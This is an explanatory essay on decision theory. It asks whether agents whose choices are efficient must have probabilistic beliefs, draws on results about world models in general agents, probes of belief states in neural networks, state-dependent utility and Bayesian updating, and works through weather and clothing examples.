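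A simple example exists if we restrict the utilities. Suppose the agent can learn whether it is raining from either a clear view out of the window or a reliable barometer. When he looks out of the window, he wears the coat in rain and the shirt in dry weather. When he reads the barometer, he does the reverse. If the same utilities apply to both decisions and he strictly prefers what he picks each time, the coat must be both better and worse than the shirt in rain, which is impossible. Kwa gives a similar case of an agent who picks the highest-rated restaurants on one website and the lowest-rated on another, but concedes that the agent might like places with good delivery food and terrible service.

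The claim fails unless the utilities are restricted, because we could always invent a utility function that awards a point for each decision that follows the agent's actual rule, which would make any behaviour optimal in every world. Kwa makes his general argument by counting possibilities rather than giving an example. He estimates that an agent would have to make roughly 10¹²⁵ decisions before the argument applied to the whole universe, or far fewer if the agent can observe only a small part of it.

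Even if the model of worlds is the shorter description, the agent may not contain it. A formula describes the path of a falling stone more briefly than a list of its positions does, but the stone doesn't contain the formula. To conclude that the agent contains the model, we must also assume that its memory is scarce, that it has enough computing power for the calculations, and that the process that shaped it tends to find short solutions. These may be reasonable assumptions about a brain or a neural network, but efficiency doesn't imply them. Kwa calls this step more speculative than the rest of his argument.

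### Agents that succeed at many goals

A model is more useful when the task keeps changing. If the shop starts selling ponchos, the man needs a new card, while the neighbour can compare the poncho with the umbrella using the beliefs she already has. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this advantage. The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds at a wide range of goals, and assumes nothing about its rationality.

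In their set-up the agent moves among a finite number of states. It can get from any state to any other, the chances of each move stay fixed, and it has at least two actions. It always sees which state it is in, and it does not randomise. Someone gives it a goal, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between two such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have, where δ is its maximum failure rate. The theorem is that we can then estimate the probabilities of all the moves just by watching how the agent responds to different goals.

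Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on three pushes in ten. We tell it to push the door ten times and to make one of two things true: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. The robot's first move must commit it to one of these. When *r* is 2, the chance of at most two openings is about 0.38, so a perfect robot chooses more than two. When *r* is 3, the chance of at most three is about 0.65, so it chooses at most three. The robot switches at the median number of openings, which is 3, and dividing by the ten pushes gives us an estimate of 0.3 for the chance that a push opens the door.

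An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late, so the estimate has a margin of error. If *P* is the true probability of a move and *P̂* is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.3, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate is guaranteed to be within about 0.07 of the truth. Increasing the depth about a hundredfold cuts this maximum error to a tenth. If its goals are long enough, even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model encoded in its behaviour.

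The guarantee is for the worst case. Richens and colleagues also tried the extraction on agents that broke their assumption, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals but did well on average, and the extracted probabilities were still close to the true ones on average.

The theorem does not show that an agent must know every probability accurately. An agent can do well without learning about very improbable moves, because a small absolute error can be a large fraction of a small probability. And if an agent pursues only goals it can reach immediately after its first action, provably no procedure can recover anything useful about the individual probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely each one is to work. Someone who dresses for the day resembles this short-sighted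 agent more than the robot, since her choice succeeds or fails at once and leads to no further steps.

#### Recoverable from behaviour, or stored inside

The robot could pass the whole test with a lookup table that has one line for each of the eleven versions of the goal, with *r* from 0 to 10. The entry would be "more than" for 0, 1 and 2, and "at most" for the rest. We can recover the figure of 0.3 from where the entries change, but no line contains it, and the robot never uses it.

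Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a model of the world, not that the agent uses the model for planning or knows what it contains. They infer that the agent's inner workings must contain the same information, since those workings determine the policy. The same is true of the eleven-line table, so this doesn't establish that the agent has separate numbers for probabilities.

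Their result is still stronger than a representation theorem in one respect. As they note, one may be able to fit beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts entirely at random and has learned nothing about its surroundings. An agent cannot succeed at many demanding goals by accident. But their procedure recovers the environment's real probabilities, regardless of what the agent believes about them. They also describe a variant that recovers the agent's own model, assuming the agent chooses nearly optimally by that model. This variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot be evidence that the agent has one.

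*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to agents that cannot see the state they are in. The failure rate must then be below one half, because otherwise an agent could choose between the two halves of every goal by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. An optimal agent must encode the probabilities of all the moves even if every state looks the same to it.

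This is because such an agent needs judgement only at the first step, when it must commit to the more probable half of the goal. After that it can wander at random, since it has unlimited time and will eventually reach the required states. It may even achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes adds that if we state the goals in terms of what the agent observes instead of hidden states, it can be optimal without encoding the underlying probabilities at all. How much of the world we can recover from an agent therefore depends on the goals we set it.

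### Reading belief states out of neural networks

An agent's behaviour doesn't settle whether it stores anything like a probability, so researchers have started to look inside neural networks. As a network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can fit a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict some quantity, and then test it on new cases.

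Researchers usually look for a *belief state*. Suppose a machine has three hidden settings, moves among them at random, and prints a letter at each step. Someone who knows how the machine works and has seen the letters so far can use conditioning to calculate the probability of each setting. These three probabilities are the belief state, and they are all she needs from the past to predict the next letter as well as possible.

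In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 such machines. The researchers had designed 30 of the machines, so those are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes could read the belief states from the activations with a peak score between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the researchers shuffled the belief states or replaced them with random ones, the scores were extremely low.

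The predictions alone would not have shown this. For most of the machines, the main model in the study was about as accurate as a lookup table that uses only the last few letters and involves no belief about hidden settings. For one family of machines, the belief state and the probabilities of the next letter carry the same information, up to a simple rescaling, so no linear probe could show whether the network tracks the hidden settings or only the letters.

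A successful probe shows that the information is present, but perhaps not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists several ways probes mislead. A probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the quantity of interest. Later stages of the network may not use what the probe reads, and a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

Researchers have found that a probe can read information from a network's activations even where changing them does not affect the output. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe could best read a language model's estimate of its conversation partner's expertise at the eighth layer, but changing the activations there had no effect on the output, which began to respond only near layer 36. The study covered one model and 28 basic conversations. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*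 (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, altering some activations changed the count even though probes could find little information about it there.

The remedy is to change the activations and see how the model's predictions change. Balcells and colleagues altered the part of the activations that their probes had identified. When they put in an appropriate belief state, the model predicted about as well as it did unaltered, and when they put in an unrelated one, its predictions became much worse.

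Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, did a similar experiment with small networks that had learned to predict two simple random processes, each responding to the other. The networks kept a separate belief state for each process. When the researchers replaced one belief state with the one that a different history would have produced, the predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those appropriate for that history. A partial replacement had an intermediate effect. The method did not work for every process they tried.

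In Agarwal's *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), small networks also came within about a thousandth of a bit of the exact Bayesian answer on tasks where memorising the answers was provably impossible, which rules out a lookup table in the ordinary sense. But networks need not compute belief states by the textbook method. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) traces predictable departures from ideal step-by-step updating to the way transformers process their input in parallel.

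These results are good evidence that some systems hold something like degrees of belief, and that these affect what the systems do. The evidence is weaker outside artificial settings. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for belief states in a large language model, where nobody knew in advance what form they should take. Only one candidate was supported by both its predictive ability and interventions, and the paper describes even that result as preliminary.

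The networks in these experiments also make predictions rather than choices, so their belief states are not weights derived from an efficient policy. One could try to connect the two by studying a network that has learned to dress for the weather. Suppose a probe reads its weight on rain as 0.5, and it takes the umbrella. If we set that part of its activations to 0.9 and it puts on the coat instead, the weight affects its choice as the theorem describes. To find out whether the weight measures the likelihood of rain or how much the network cares about outcomes in the rain, we would have to see whether the change also makes it forecast rain.

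## Whether the weights must obey the laws of probability

The weights from the Pareto theorem obey the laws of probability almost by definition. The proof makes them non-negative and scales them to sum to one, and the weight of a set of worlds is the sum of its members' weights.

This leaves open whether one set of weights fits all of an agent's choices. If one does, it may still mix how likely she thinks each world is with how much she cares about it. Her degrees of belief, if she has any, also might not add up the way the weights do.

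### One set of weights for several choices

Suppose the agent also has to book a table for lunch. An indoor table has a utility of 10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and an outdoor table has a utility of 0 if it rains and 30 if it stays dry. With a weight of *p* on rain, the indoor table has an expected utility of 10*p* and the outdoor one 30(1 − *p*). The indoor table is therefore at least as good when *p* is 0.75 or more.

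She takes the umbrella and books the indoor table. Each choice is Pareto-efficient on its own, so each has weights that support it. But the weight on rain must be at most 0.7 to support taking the umbrella and at least 0.75 to support booking the indoor table, so no weight supports both.

She could also have done better. If the utilities of clothes and lunch add up, the umbrella and the indoor table are together worth 17 in the rain and 7 in dry weather. If she instead wore the coat and used a random device that picked the indoor table with probability 0.7 and the outdoor one otherwise, she would get 10 + 7 = 17 in the rain, which is the same, and 0 + 0.3 × 30 = 9 in dry weather, which is 2 more.

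She loses because she trades at two different rates. By taking the umbrella instead of the coat, she gives up 3 units of utility in the rain to gain 7 in dry weather. At the restaurant, where each unit in the rain trades for three in dry weather, giving up the same 3 would have gained her 9. She should have kept the coat and given up the 3 units at lunch.

To rule this out, we have to apply the test of efficiency to the whole policy, which here means a choice of clothes together with a choice of table:

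| Clothes and table | Rain | Dry | Weights on rain that support the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat, indoor | 20 | 0 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Coat, outdoor | 10 | 30 | 0.7 to 0.75 |
| Umbrella, indoor | 17 | 7 | none |
| Umbrella, outdoor | 7 | 37 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Shirt, indoor | 10 | 10 | none |
| Shirt, outdoor | 0 | 40 | 0 to 0.3 |

If a pair of choices is efficient and mixing is allowed, the theorem gives weights under which the pair maximizes total expected utility. Each choice in the pair also maximizes expected utility under the same weights. If her choice of clothes did not, she could switch to clothes with a higher expected utility, leave the table as it was, and raise the total.

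This argument works only if the utilities of the two choices are on the same scale and can be added. If the outdoor table were worth only 20 in dry weather, choosing the indoor table would require a weight of only two thirds, and any weight from two thirds to 0.7 would fit both choices. If the coat made an outdoor lunch more pleasant in the cold, we would have to list a utility for each combination of clothes and table. The theorem would still supply weights for the combined choice, but we could no longer evaluate the clothes on their own.

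Wei Dai raised the general problem in his comments on *A fungibility theorem*. He argued that a decision procedure can always pick an efficient outcome from the available options without maximising any fixed weighted sum, because different sets of options may call for different weights.

The rule of multiplying utility in the rain by utility in dry weather is a procedure of this kind. It selects the umbrella. At lunch it selects a fair coin toss between the tables, which is worth 5 in the rain and 15 in dry weather. Only a weight of exactly 0.75 supports the coin toss. Together the two choices yield 12 in the rain and 22 in dry weather. Wearing the coat and taking the indoor table with chance 0.2 would also yield 12 in the rain, but 24 in dry weather.

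Another participant answered that an agent can judge her whole procedure by its average results if she has probabilities for the sets of options she will face. Suppose a fair coin decides each day whether she has to choose clothes or a table. The multiplying rule then averages 6 in the rain and 11 in dry weather, while the alternative averages 6 and 12. A procedure that is efficient by this wider test does maximise a single weighted sum.

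Dai replied that the weights would still depend on which options the agent expected to face. The multiplying rule is again an example. If she applies it once to clothes and lunch together, she chooses the coat and the outdoor table, whose product is 300. The pair is efficient, but she now wears a coat because she is going out to lunch, even though lunch doesn't affect how useful a coat is. If her weights were fixed, lunch would not affect what she wears unless two options were tied.

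Dai is right that an agent can make each choice efficiently without having a stable set of weights. The theorem guarantees a single set only for the choices that one efficient policy covers. People rarely plan their clothes, lunches and insurance as one policy, so there may be no single set of weights that fits everything a person does.

### Separating the weights from utility

Now suppose that the agent's choices are perfectly consistent, and that the only weights that fit them are one half on rain and one half on dry weather. We still cannot conclude that she thinks rain as likely as not. If we halve all the utilities in the rain and change the weights to two thirds and one third, every option's expected utility falls to two thirds of what it was:

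| | Weights 1/2 and 1/2, original utilities | Weights 2/3 and 1/3, rain utilities halved |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | 5 | 3.33 |
| Umbrella | 7 | 4.67 |
| Shirt | 5 | 3.33 |

The ranking stays the same. Observing more choices of this kind wouldn't help, since we can halve the value of a rainy lunch too. Both pairs of weights obey the laws of probability, so we can't use those laws to determine which pair, if either, represents her beliefs.

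Savage's axioms exclude only some kinds of state-dependent utility. One of his postulates requires an agent's preferences between outcomes to be the same in every world. Someone who prefers soup to ice cream in the rain but ice cream in dry weather violates it. But an agent for whom everything matters half as much in the rain satisfies it, because halving the utilities in one world doesn't change the order of the outcomes there.

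#### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

Aumann put the problem to Savage in a letter that Jacques Drèze later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). A man's wife needs a dangerous operation, and he thinks she has an even chance of surviving it. He can bet $100 on her survival or on the toss of a coin. He may prefer to bet on her survival, because money would mean little to him without her.

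Suppose he believes she has a 0.5 chance of living, and the $100 is worth 1 to him if she lives and 0.25 if she dies. A ticket that pays if she lives is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A ticket that pays with chance *q* on a roulette wheel is worth *q* × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.625*q*. He is indifferent between the tickets when *q* is 0.8, so the method that Anscombe and Aumann had published eight years earlier would assign her survival a weight of 0.8 rather than 0.5.

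Savage wrote back the same month and conceded that the difficulty was serious, but he was still prepared to describe outcomes so that each one is worth the same in every world. He admitted that this leads to odd language, such as saying that he wouldn't mind being hanged as long as it didn't damage his health or reputation.

This defence would require the man to compare impossible options. If the outcome is "$100 and my wife is alive", it can have the same value everywhere, but it cannot occur in a world where she has died. Savage's theory needs preferences about options that yield such an outcome in every world. The man may be able to imagine these options, but nobody could observe him choosing one.

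#### Betting in dollars and in yen

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane argued that the odds a person considers fair need not match her degrees of belief. The two can differ when bets pay out in different currencies. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow. A trader thinks the two rates are equally likely, and she cares only about how many dollars she ends up with.

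She will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the rate is 100, so the weight of that world in her dollar bets is 0.5. Now suppose all payments are in yen, settled tomorrow. A ticket that pays 100 yen if the rate is 100 is worth a dollar in that world and nothing in the other, or 50 cents on average. She will pay 60 yen for it, because 60 yen is worth 60 cents at the first rate and 40 cents at the second, which also averages 50 cents. The weight of the same world in her yen bets is therefore 0.6.

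An observer who assumes the dollar has a constant value will say that the agent's degree of belief is 0.5, and one who assumes the yen does will say 0.6. In each currency, her bets are consistent and the weights on the two worlds sum to one. We know that 0.5 is correct only because the example stipulates what she believes.

#### Why Karni calls Savage's probabilities untestable

The economist Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives a short general proof. Let π(*s*) be Savage's probability for world *s*, and *u*(*x*) the utility of outcome *x*. Choose any positive number γ(*s*) for each world, and let E(γ) be the average of these numbers weighted by π. Then define

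π̂(*s*) = π(*s*)γ(*s*) / E(γ)  and  *û*(*x*, *s*) = *u*(*x*) / γ(*s*)

When we multiply the new probability by the new utility, γ(*s*) cancels, leaving the old product divided by E(γ). Because E(γ) is the same for every world, the ranking of options cannot change. In the weather example, γ is 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather, and E(γ) is 1.5. The new probability of rain is 0.5 × 2/1.5, or two thirds, and the utilities in the rain are halved.

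Savage's theorem yields a single set of probabilities only because it uses the same utilities in every world. Karni points out that this is a convention, which no axiom implies and no choice could refute. He therefore calls the claim that Savage's probabilities are the agent's beliefs "untestable", even if the agent satisfies every axiom and has beliefs that a probability function can represent.

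Karni believes that such beliefs exist as measurable states of mind and that getting them wrong can have bad consequences. He cites work on moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. An insurer might describe a customer's present preferences correctly but attribute them to the wrong probabilities and utilities. When new information requires a change of policy, the insurer might then offer one that the customer is willing to buy but that gives him too little reason to be careful.

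#### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to use chances that everybody accepts. Kenneth Arrow assumed objective probabilities for the worlds when he wrote about state-dependent preferences in 1974, because he thought observation could not uniquely separate tastes from beliefs. Suppose Alice and Beth make the same choices, but Alice thinks rain has a chance of one half and uses the values in the original table, while Beth thinks it has a chance of two thirds and values everything in the rain half as much as Alice does. A forecast that both trust now gives rain a chance of 75 per cent. Alice's weight on rain becomes 0.75, so she wears the coat. Beth's products are 0.75 × ½ = 0.375 for rain and 0.25 for dry weather, which scale to 0.6 and 0.4, so she still carries the umbrella.

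As we saw, a grey sky would not distinguish the agents if they agreed on how much more probable a grey sky is in rainy weather. The forecast does distinguish them, because it replaces their opinions about rain instead of adding to them. But to measure utilities this way, we must assume something about the agents' beliefs, namely that each agent believes the forecast.

Peter Fishburn proposed in 1973 that we ask about options conditional on different events. The agent might compare having dinner on a rainy day with having dinner on a dry one. Her answers would show how the two utility scales match, and we could then work out her probabilities. But she can't choose the weather, so these preferences may never show up in anything she does.

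Karni looks for the missing evidence in actions that influence how things turn out. In one of his examples, a person gets a blood test for cholesterol and then chooses a diet and exercise regime together with insurance. The test result is an observation, the regime is an action, and the person's later state of health is an effect. The insurance is a bet, since the amount it pays depends on the effect. A strategy specifies an action and a bet for each possible test result and for the case where there is no test.

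The theory starts from preferences among strategies. It requires them to be complete, transitive and continuous, and it adds a condition similar to Savage's version of independence. It also requires two things that connect the parts:

- Given a state of health, how strongly the person prefers one sum of money to another doesn't depend on the regime or the test result.
- Information that she cannot use to choose a bet does not change her preferences among bets.

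Karni can then identify bets whose payments make up for the effects, so that the person is equally well off whether or not she falls ill. Someone with such a bet no longer has a reason to diet for the sake of her health. She still minds the effort of dieting, but she minds it equally whatever the test showed. An observer can use this pattern to identify the bet without assuming what illness is worth to her. Karni's theorem then gives a unique set of probabilities for effects and observations, and these probabilities may differ between actions.

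Karni's remedy works better for heart disease than for rain. The agent cannot make rain more or less likely, so she has no incentive to try to prevent it that insurance could remove. The Pareto theorem also requires that her choices not influence which world is actual, which excludes the actions Karni relies on. For the weather, we have to supplement her choices with an assumption about what she values or believes.

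### Whether degrees of belief must add up

Even if we know the agent's utilities, her own degrees of belief might not add up, although the weights from an efficient policy do. For example, when she thinks only about whether it will rain, she is 80 per cent confident of rain and 20 per cent confident of dry weather. When she thinks about the sky as well, her degrees of belief are those in the earlier table, which total only 0.5 for rain, so her beliefs violate additivity.

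If she calculates expected utility in the ordinary way, this can leave her worse off. She books lunch with only rain and dry weather in mind, so the indoor table is worth 8 to her and the outdoor one 6. She then thinks about the sky while choosing her clothes, which makes the umbrella worth 7 and the coat 5. She ends up with the umbrella and the indoor table, the pair she can beat by taking the coat and choosing a table at random.

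The loss came from combining her beliefs with one particular rule for making choices, so it does not show that efficiency requires additive beliefs. With a different rule, beliefs that break the laws of probability may lead to the same choices as beliefs that obey them.

#### A scale of belief from 1 to 10

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, uses this possibility against the argument from representation theorems to the laws of probability. Take the probability function *p* that fits an agent's choices and define a new measure of belief:

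*b*(E) = 9*p*(E) + 1

The function *b* gives an impossible event a degree of belief of 1 and a certain event 10. If the neighbour's probability of rain is 0.9, then *b* is 9.1 for rain and 1.9 for dry weather. These add up to 11, although *b* for "rain or dry" is 10. So *b* violates additivity as well as the law that a certain event has probability 1.

To keep her choices the same, we change the rule. For each event, she multiplies the utility of the outcome by *b* and then subtracts the utility once, and she adds up the results:

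- coat: (9.1 × 10 − 10) + (1.9 × 0 − 0) = 81
- umbrella: (9.1 × 7 − 7) + (1.9 × 7 − 7) = 63
- shirt: (9.1 × 0 − 0) + (1.9 × 10 − 10) = 9

Her ordinary expected utilities are 9, 7 and 1, and each new score is nine times as large. The subtraction removes the extra 1 that the new scale adds to every degree of belief. The same calculation works for any options and any probabilities, so anyone who satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory also fits Zynda's rule.

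Zynda concludes that being representable as having probabilities isn't necessarily the same as having them. He sees a few ways to still defend the laws of probability with representation theorems. We could treat talk of degrees of belief as only a way of interpreting preferences, so that there is no fact that would make the rival numbers wrong. We could treat degrees of belief as purely qualitative, so that the arithmetic doesn't matter. Or we could add other arguments, for example that ordinary probabilities are simpler, to show that only they correctly describe the person's state of mind.

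#### When two sets of numbers describe the same beliefs

Elliott replies to Zynda in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a recent draft. He agrees that beliefs are real states that help cause our preferences, but he thinks Zynda's rival theory is the usual one in different notation.

The alternative view is that only one set of numbers can be correct. Elliott finds this assumption in Hájek's response to Zynda. Hájek asked which function matches the agent's degrees of belief, and observed that a function that breaks the standard axioms is not a probability function. Elliott accepts the observation but thinks it misses the point, because degrees of belief are not numbers. He suspects they are patterns of connections between neurons. To say that they obey the laws of probability is to say that some probability function represents them accurately, though another function could represent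 the same beliefs differently.

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, since changing them doesn't affect what the agent prefers. Multiplying all the agent's probabilities by ten doesn't affect its preferences either. Elliott infers that a degree of belief of 9 on a scale out of 10 can be the same as one of 0.9 on a scale out of 1, just as 100 centimetres is the same length as 1 metre.

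Zynda's scale is harder to defend, because putting its numbers into the ordinary rule can change the choice. If the probability of rain is 0.72, the coat's expected utility of 7.2 beats the umbrella's 7. On Zynda's scale, the degrees of belief in rain and no rain are 7.48 and 3.52, and the ordinary rule would favor the umbrella, 77 to 74.8.

Elliott answers with another example about length. We could measure a rod by 10 raised to the power of its length in metres. Rods of 1 and 2 metres would then measure 10 and 100, and the two laid end to end would measure 1,000, the product of those numbers. These are good measurements, but they don't work in formulas written for metres.

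Hooke's law, for instance, says that the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to how far we stretch it. On the new scale, a stretch of zero has the number 1, so the old formula would wrongly give a nonzero force for an unstretched spring. We have to rewrite the formula to suit the scale, but it still describes the same spring. In Elliott's view, Zynda's extra subtraction is a change of this kind.

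Probabilities can also be replaced by numbers that multiply instead of add. Let the degree of belief in an event be 10 raised to the power of its probability. An event with probability one half then has a degree of belief of about 3.16. If two such events exclude each other and cover every case, their degrees of belief multiply to 10, the number for certainty. To score an option, the agent raises the degree of belief in each event to the power of the option's utility in that event, then multiplies the results. At a 90 per cent chance of rain, the coat scores 10⁹, the umbrella 10⁷ and the shirt 10, so the options rank in the same order as before.

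But if every rewriting counted as the same theory, having beliefs would be nothing more than having certain preferences. Elliott therefore sets conditions. In expected utility theory, any probabilities can go with any utilities, and together they determine preferences. A rewritten theory must keep this independence and yield the same preferences, and each new number must depend only on the old number it replaces. Zynda's scale meets these conditions, because a probability of 0.9 becomes 9.1 whatever the event, and the utilities are unchanged. The multiplying scale meets them too.

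No conversion of scale connects the state-dependent utilities to the original ones. When we halved the utilities in the rain, the coat's 10 in the rain became 5, but the shirt's 10 in dry weather remained 10. A conversion of scale would have turned both 10s into the same number. Alice and Beth therefore have different states of mind even while they make the same choices. This fits the example, since the trusted forecast later led them to dress differently.

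#### Belief and caution

In another of Elliott's examples, an agent's degree of belief in each event is the square root of its usual probability. If the usual probability of rain is one half, she is about 0.71 confident of rain and also 0.71 confident of dry weather, so her degrees of belief are not additive. She is also cautious about risk, and squares her degree of belief before using it to weigh the better outcome. For the coat, this gives 0.71² × 10, or about 5. She therefore makes the same choices as someone who is 50 per cent confident of each and has no special attitude to risk.

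Elliott doesn't count this as a change of notation. On the usual reading, caution is a separate part of the agent's psychology, and the other person has none. We could instead read the belief and the caution as two components of what is a single degree of belief in the ordinary theory. Even then, 0.71 would represent only one component, so it would not be another name for 0.5.

Elliott also rejects the view that only what all the rival measures share can be real. Many philosophers attribute this view to Zynda and take it to mean that only the order of a person's beliefs is real, though Elliott allows that Zynda may have meant something weaker. The scale in metres and the scale with powers of 10 rank rods in the same order but differ on addition, and that doesn't make adding lengths in metres meaningless. Similarly, more than the order of a person's beliefs can be real, because the size of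 a degree of belief affects how she trades utility in one world for utility in another.

Elliott's reply shows that Zynda's example does not establish that an agent with the right preferences might lack probabilistic beliefs. If an agent's beliefs are measured on a scale from 1 to 10 and she uses them according to Zynda's rule, a probability function still represents them. The cautious agent better supports Zynda's conclusion, because her choices satisfy the axioms even though, on the usual reading, her degrees of belief break the laws of probability.

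A roulette wheel might reveal whether an agent is cautious in the sense that she squares her degrees of belief when weighing outcomes, but only if she accepts the wheel's stated chances. Suppose a ticket has a stated 0.5 chance of winning a dinner, and going without dinner has a utility of 0 for her. If she believes the stated chance and squares it, the ticket is worth a quarter as much to her as the dinner. If it is worth half as much, either she isn't cautious or her degree of belief differs from the stated chance, and we can't tell which from her choices alone.

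## Whether the agent must update by Bayes' rule

The laws of probability apply to an agent's degrees of belief at a single time, so they don't determine what she should believe after she learns something. The Pareto theorem applies to policies, which specify what she does after each possible observation. It implies that she acts as if she had conditioned on what she observes, but it doesn't settle whether her beliefs have to change.

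### Why the other worlds drop out

Suppose the agent hears a forecast before she gets dressed. It is either wet or fine, so there are four worlds, and her policy maximises the weighted sum of utilities with these weights:

| | Wet forecast | Fine forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Dry | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Write *a* for what she wears after a wet forecast and *b* for what she wears after a fine one. If *u*(*a*, rain) is the utility of wearing *a* in the rain, and so on, the weighted sum is

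[0.4*u*(*a*, rain) + 0.1*u*(*a*, dry)] + [0.1*u*(*b*, rain) + 0.4*u*(*b*, dry)]

The worlds with a wet forecast are in the left-hand bracket and those with a fine forecast are in the right-hand one. Changing *a* has no effect on the right-hand bracket. So if the policy maximises the whole sum, *a* must maximise the left-hand bracket. Now divide that bracket by 0.5, the total weight of a wet forecast:

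0.8*u*(*a*, rain) + 0.2*u*(*a*, dry)

Dividing by a positive number doesn't affect which option is best, and 0.8 and 0.2 are the weights we get by conditioning on a wet forecast. The agent therefore chooses the option with the highest conditional expected utility. After a wet forecast the coat is worth 8, the umbrella 7 and the shirt 2. After a fine one the coat is worth 2 and the shirt 8, so her policy is "coat if wet, shirt if fine".

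The same steps work for any number of worlds and observations. If *w*(*s*) is the weight on world *s*, the option that the policy assigns to an observation *o* must maximise

Σ *w*(*s*)*u*(*a*, *s*) / *w*(*o*)

where the sum covers only the worlds in which the agent observes *o*, and *w*(*o*) is their total weight. Conversely, a policy that picks the best option after every observation maximises the whole sum.

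Wentworth gives this argument in *Distributed Decisions*, using the example of someone who wants to watch a film in the evening. Once he knows that the film isn't on Netflix, nothing he does can affect the worlds where it is, so he can leave them out of the sum. Wentworth adds that some puzzles in decision theory break this assumption. For instance, a friend who is good at predicting the agent might give her a present on days with a fine forecast, but only if he expects her to wear a shirt after a wet forecast. What she does after a wet forecast then affects the worlds with a fine forecast, so she can't leave those worlds out.

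The division also requires *w*(*o*) to be above zero. Suppose the forecast might also be for snow, and every world with that forecast has weight zero. The snow bracket is then zero whatever she wears, so any choice maximises the sum. Critch and Russell likewise note that an optimal policy can do anything after an observation with probability zero. Pareto efficiency is slightly stricter, because her policy would still be inefficient if she took the torn umbrella after a forecast of snow when she could have taken the sound one.

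### Efficient ways to ignore a forecast

By these weights, following the forecast is better than carrying the umbrella every day, and much better than doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests:

| Policy | Rain, wet forecast | Rain, fine forecast | Dry, wet forecast | Dry, fine forecast | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat if wet, shirt if fine | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Always the umbrella | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
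| Shirt if wet, coat if fine | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

All three policies are nevertheless efficient. Always carrying the umbrella maximises the sum when each world has a weight of 0.25. Reversing the forecast maximises it when the two worlds where the forecast is wrong have weights of 0.4 each and the two where it is right have weights of 0.1 each. All nine policies are efficient, because the two forecasts have no worlds in common. We can therefore choose the weights for each forecast separately, and each of the three options is best under some positive weights.

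An agent who acts on the opposite of the forecast also conditions perfectly, in the sense that her choices fit the conditional weights. She acts as if she thinks the forecaster is usually wrong. If he is usually right, she will often get wet, but the derivation doesn't rule out her starting weights. One decision therefore can't show that an agent learns sensibly from what she observes.

The result changes if we include the forecaster's reliability in the problem. Suppose the only worlds are rain and dry weather, and the forecast has a known 0.8 chance of being right in each. Following the forecast then yields an average of 8 in both worlds, always carrying the umbrella yields 7, and reversing the forecast yields 2, so the last two policies are no longer efficient. But this assumes that the chance of 0.8 is correct, which an agent would have to learn from the forecaster's record.

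### Plans and changes of belief

The conditional weight of 0.8 on rain is a ratio of weights that the agent has before she hears the forecast, so she can already plan to wear the coat if the forecast is wet. She updates later, when she hears a wet forecast and her confidence in rain rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Hammond treats updating as a further requirement in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, where he describes a Bayesian agent as one who attaches probabilities to events, maximises expected utility and also revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule when she receives new information.

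Philosophers have meant several things by the rule. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, separates how a person actually changes her beliefs from how she plans to change them and how she is disposed to change them. Someone might sincerely plan to be 80 per cent confident of rain after a wet forecast, but be disposed to panic and become certain of it. If the forecast is dry, her actual beliefs never show this mismatch. Pettigrew points out that the usual arguments are about plans or dispositions, and only indirectly support claims about how people actually change their beliefs.

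The Pareto theorem establishes less than any of these, because it is only about what she wears. She could hear a wet forecast, put on her coat as planned and remain 50 per cent confident of rain, and her choices would still fit the conditional weights.

Wentworth's film example shows that a group can also condition without keeping a running state of belief. Wentworth checks Netflix while his friend goes through a pile of DVDs. The friend doesn't find the film there and then looks on Netflix too, not knowing that Wentworth has already checked it. If the two shared one set of beliefs and updated it with each discovery, they would not search the same place twice. Yet each acts as well as possible given what they know, and when messages are slow, searching twice may be quicker than waiting for an answer. Wentworth describes companies similarly. A cashier responds to customers in the shop while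 an editor elsewhere changes an advertisement, and most of what each learns never reaches the other.

A commenter replied that the friends might only be crossing places off a list, starting with whichever came to mind or was easiest to check. This is a fair description of how people look for films, and it is compatible with the derivation, which requires only that their choices fit some conditional weights. A single model of the worlds may describe the group more compactly once there are many decisions, but that doesn't make the model a belief that anyone in the group updates.

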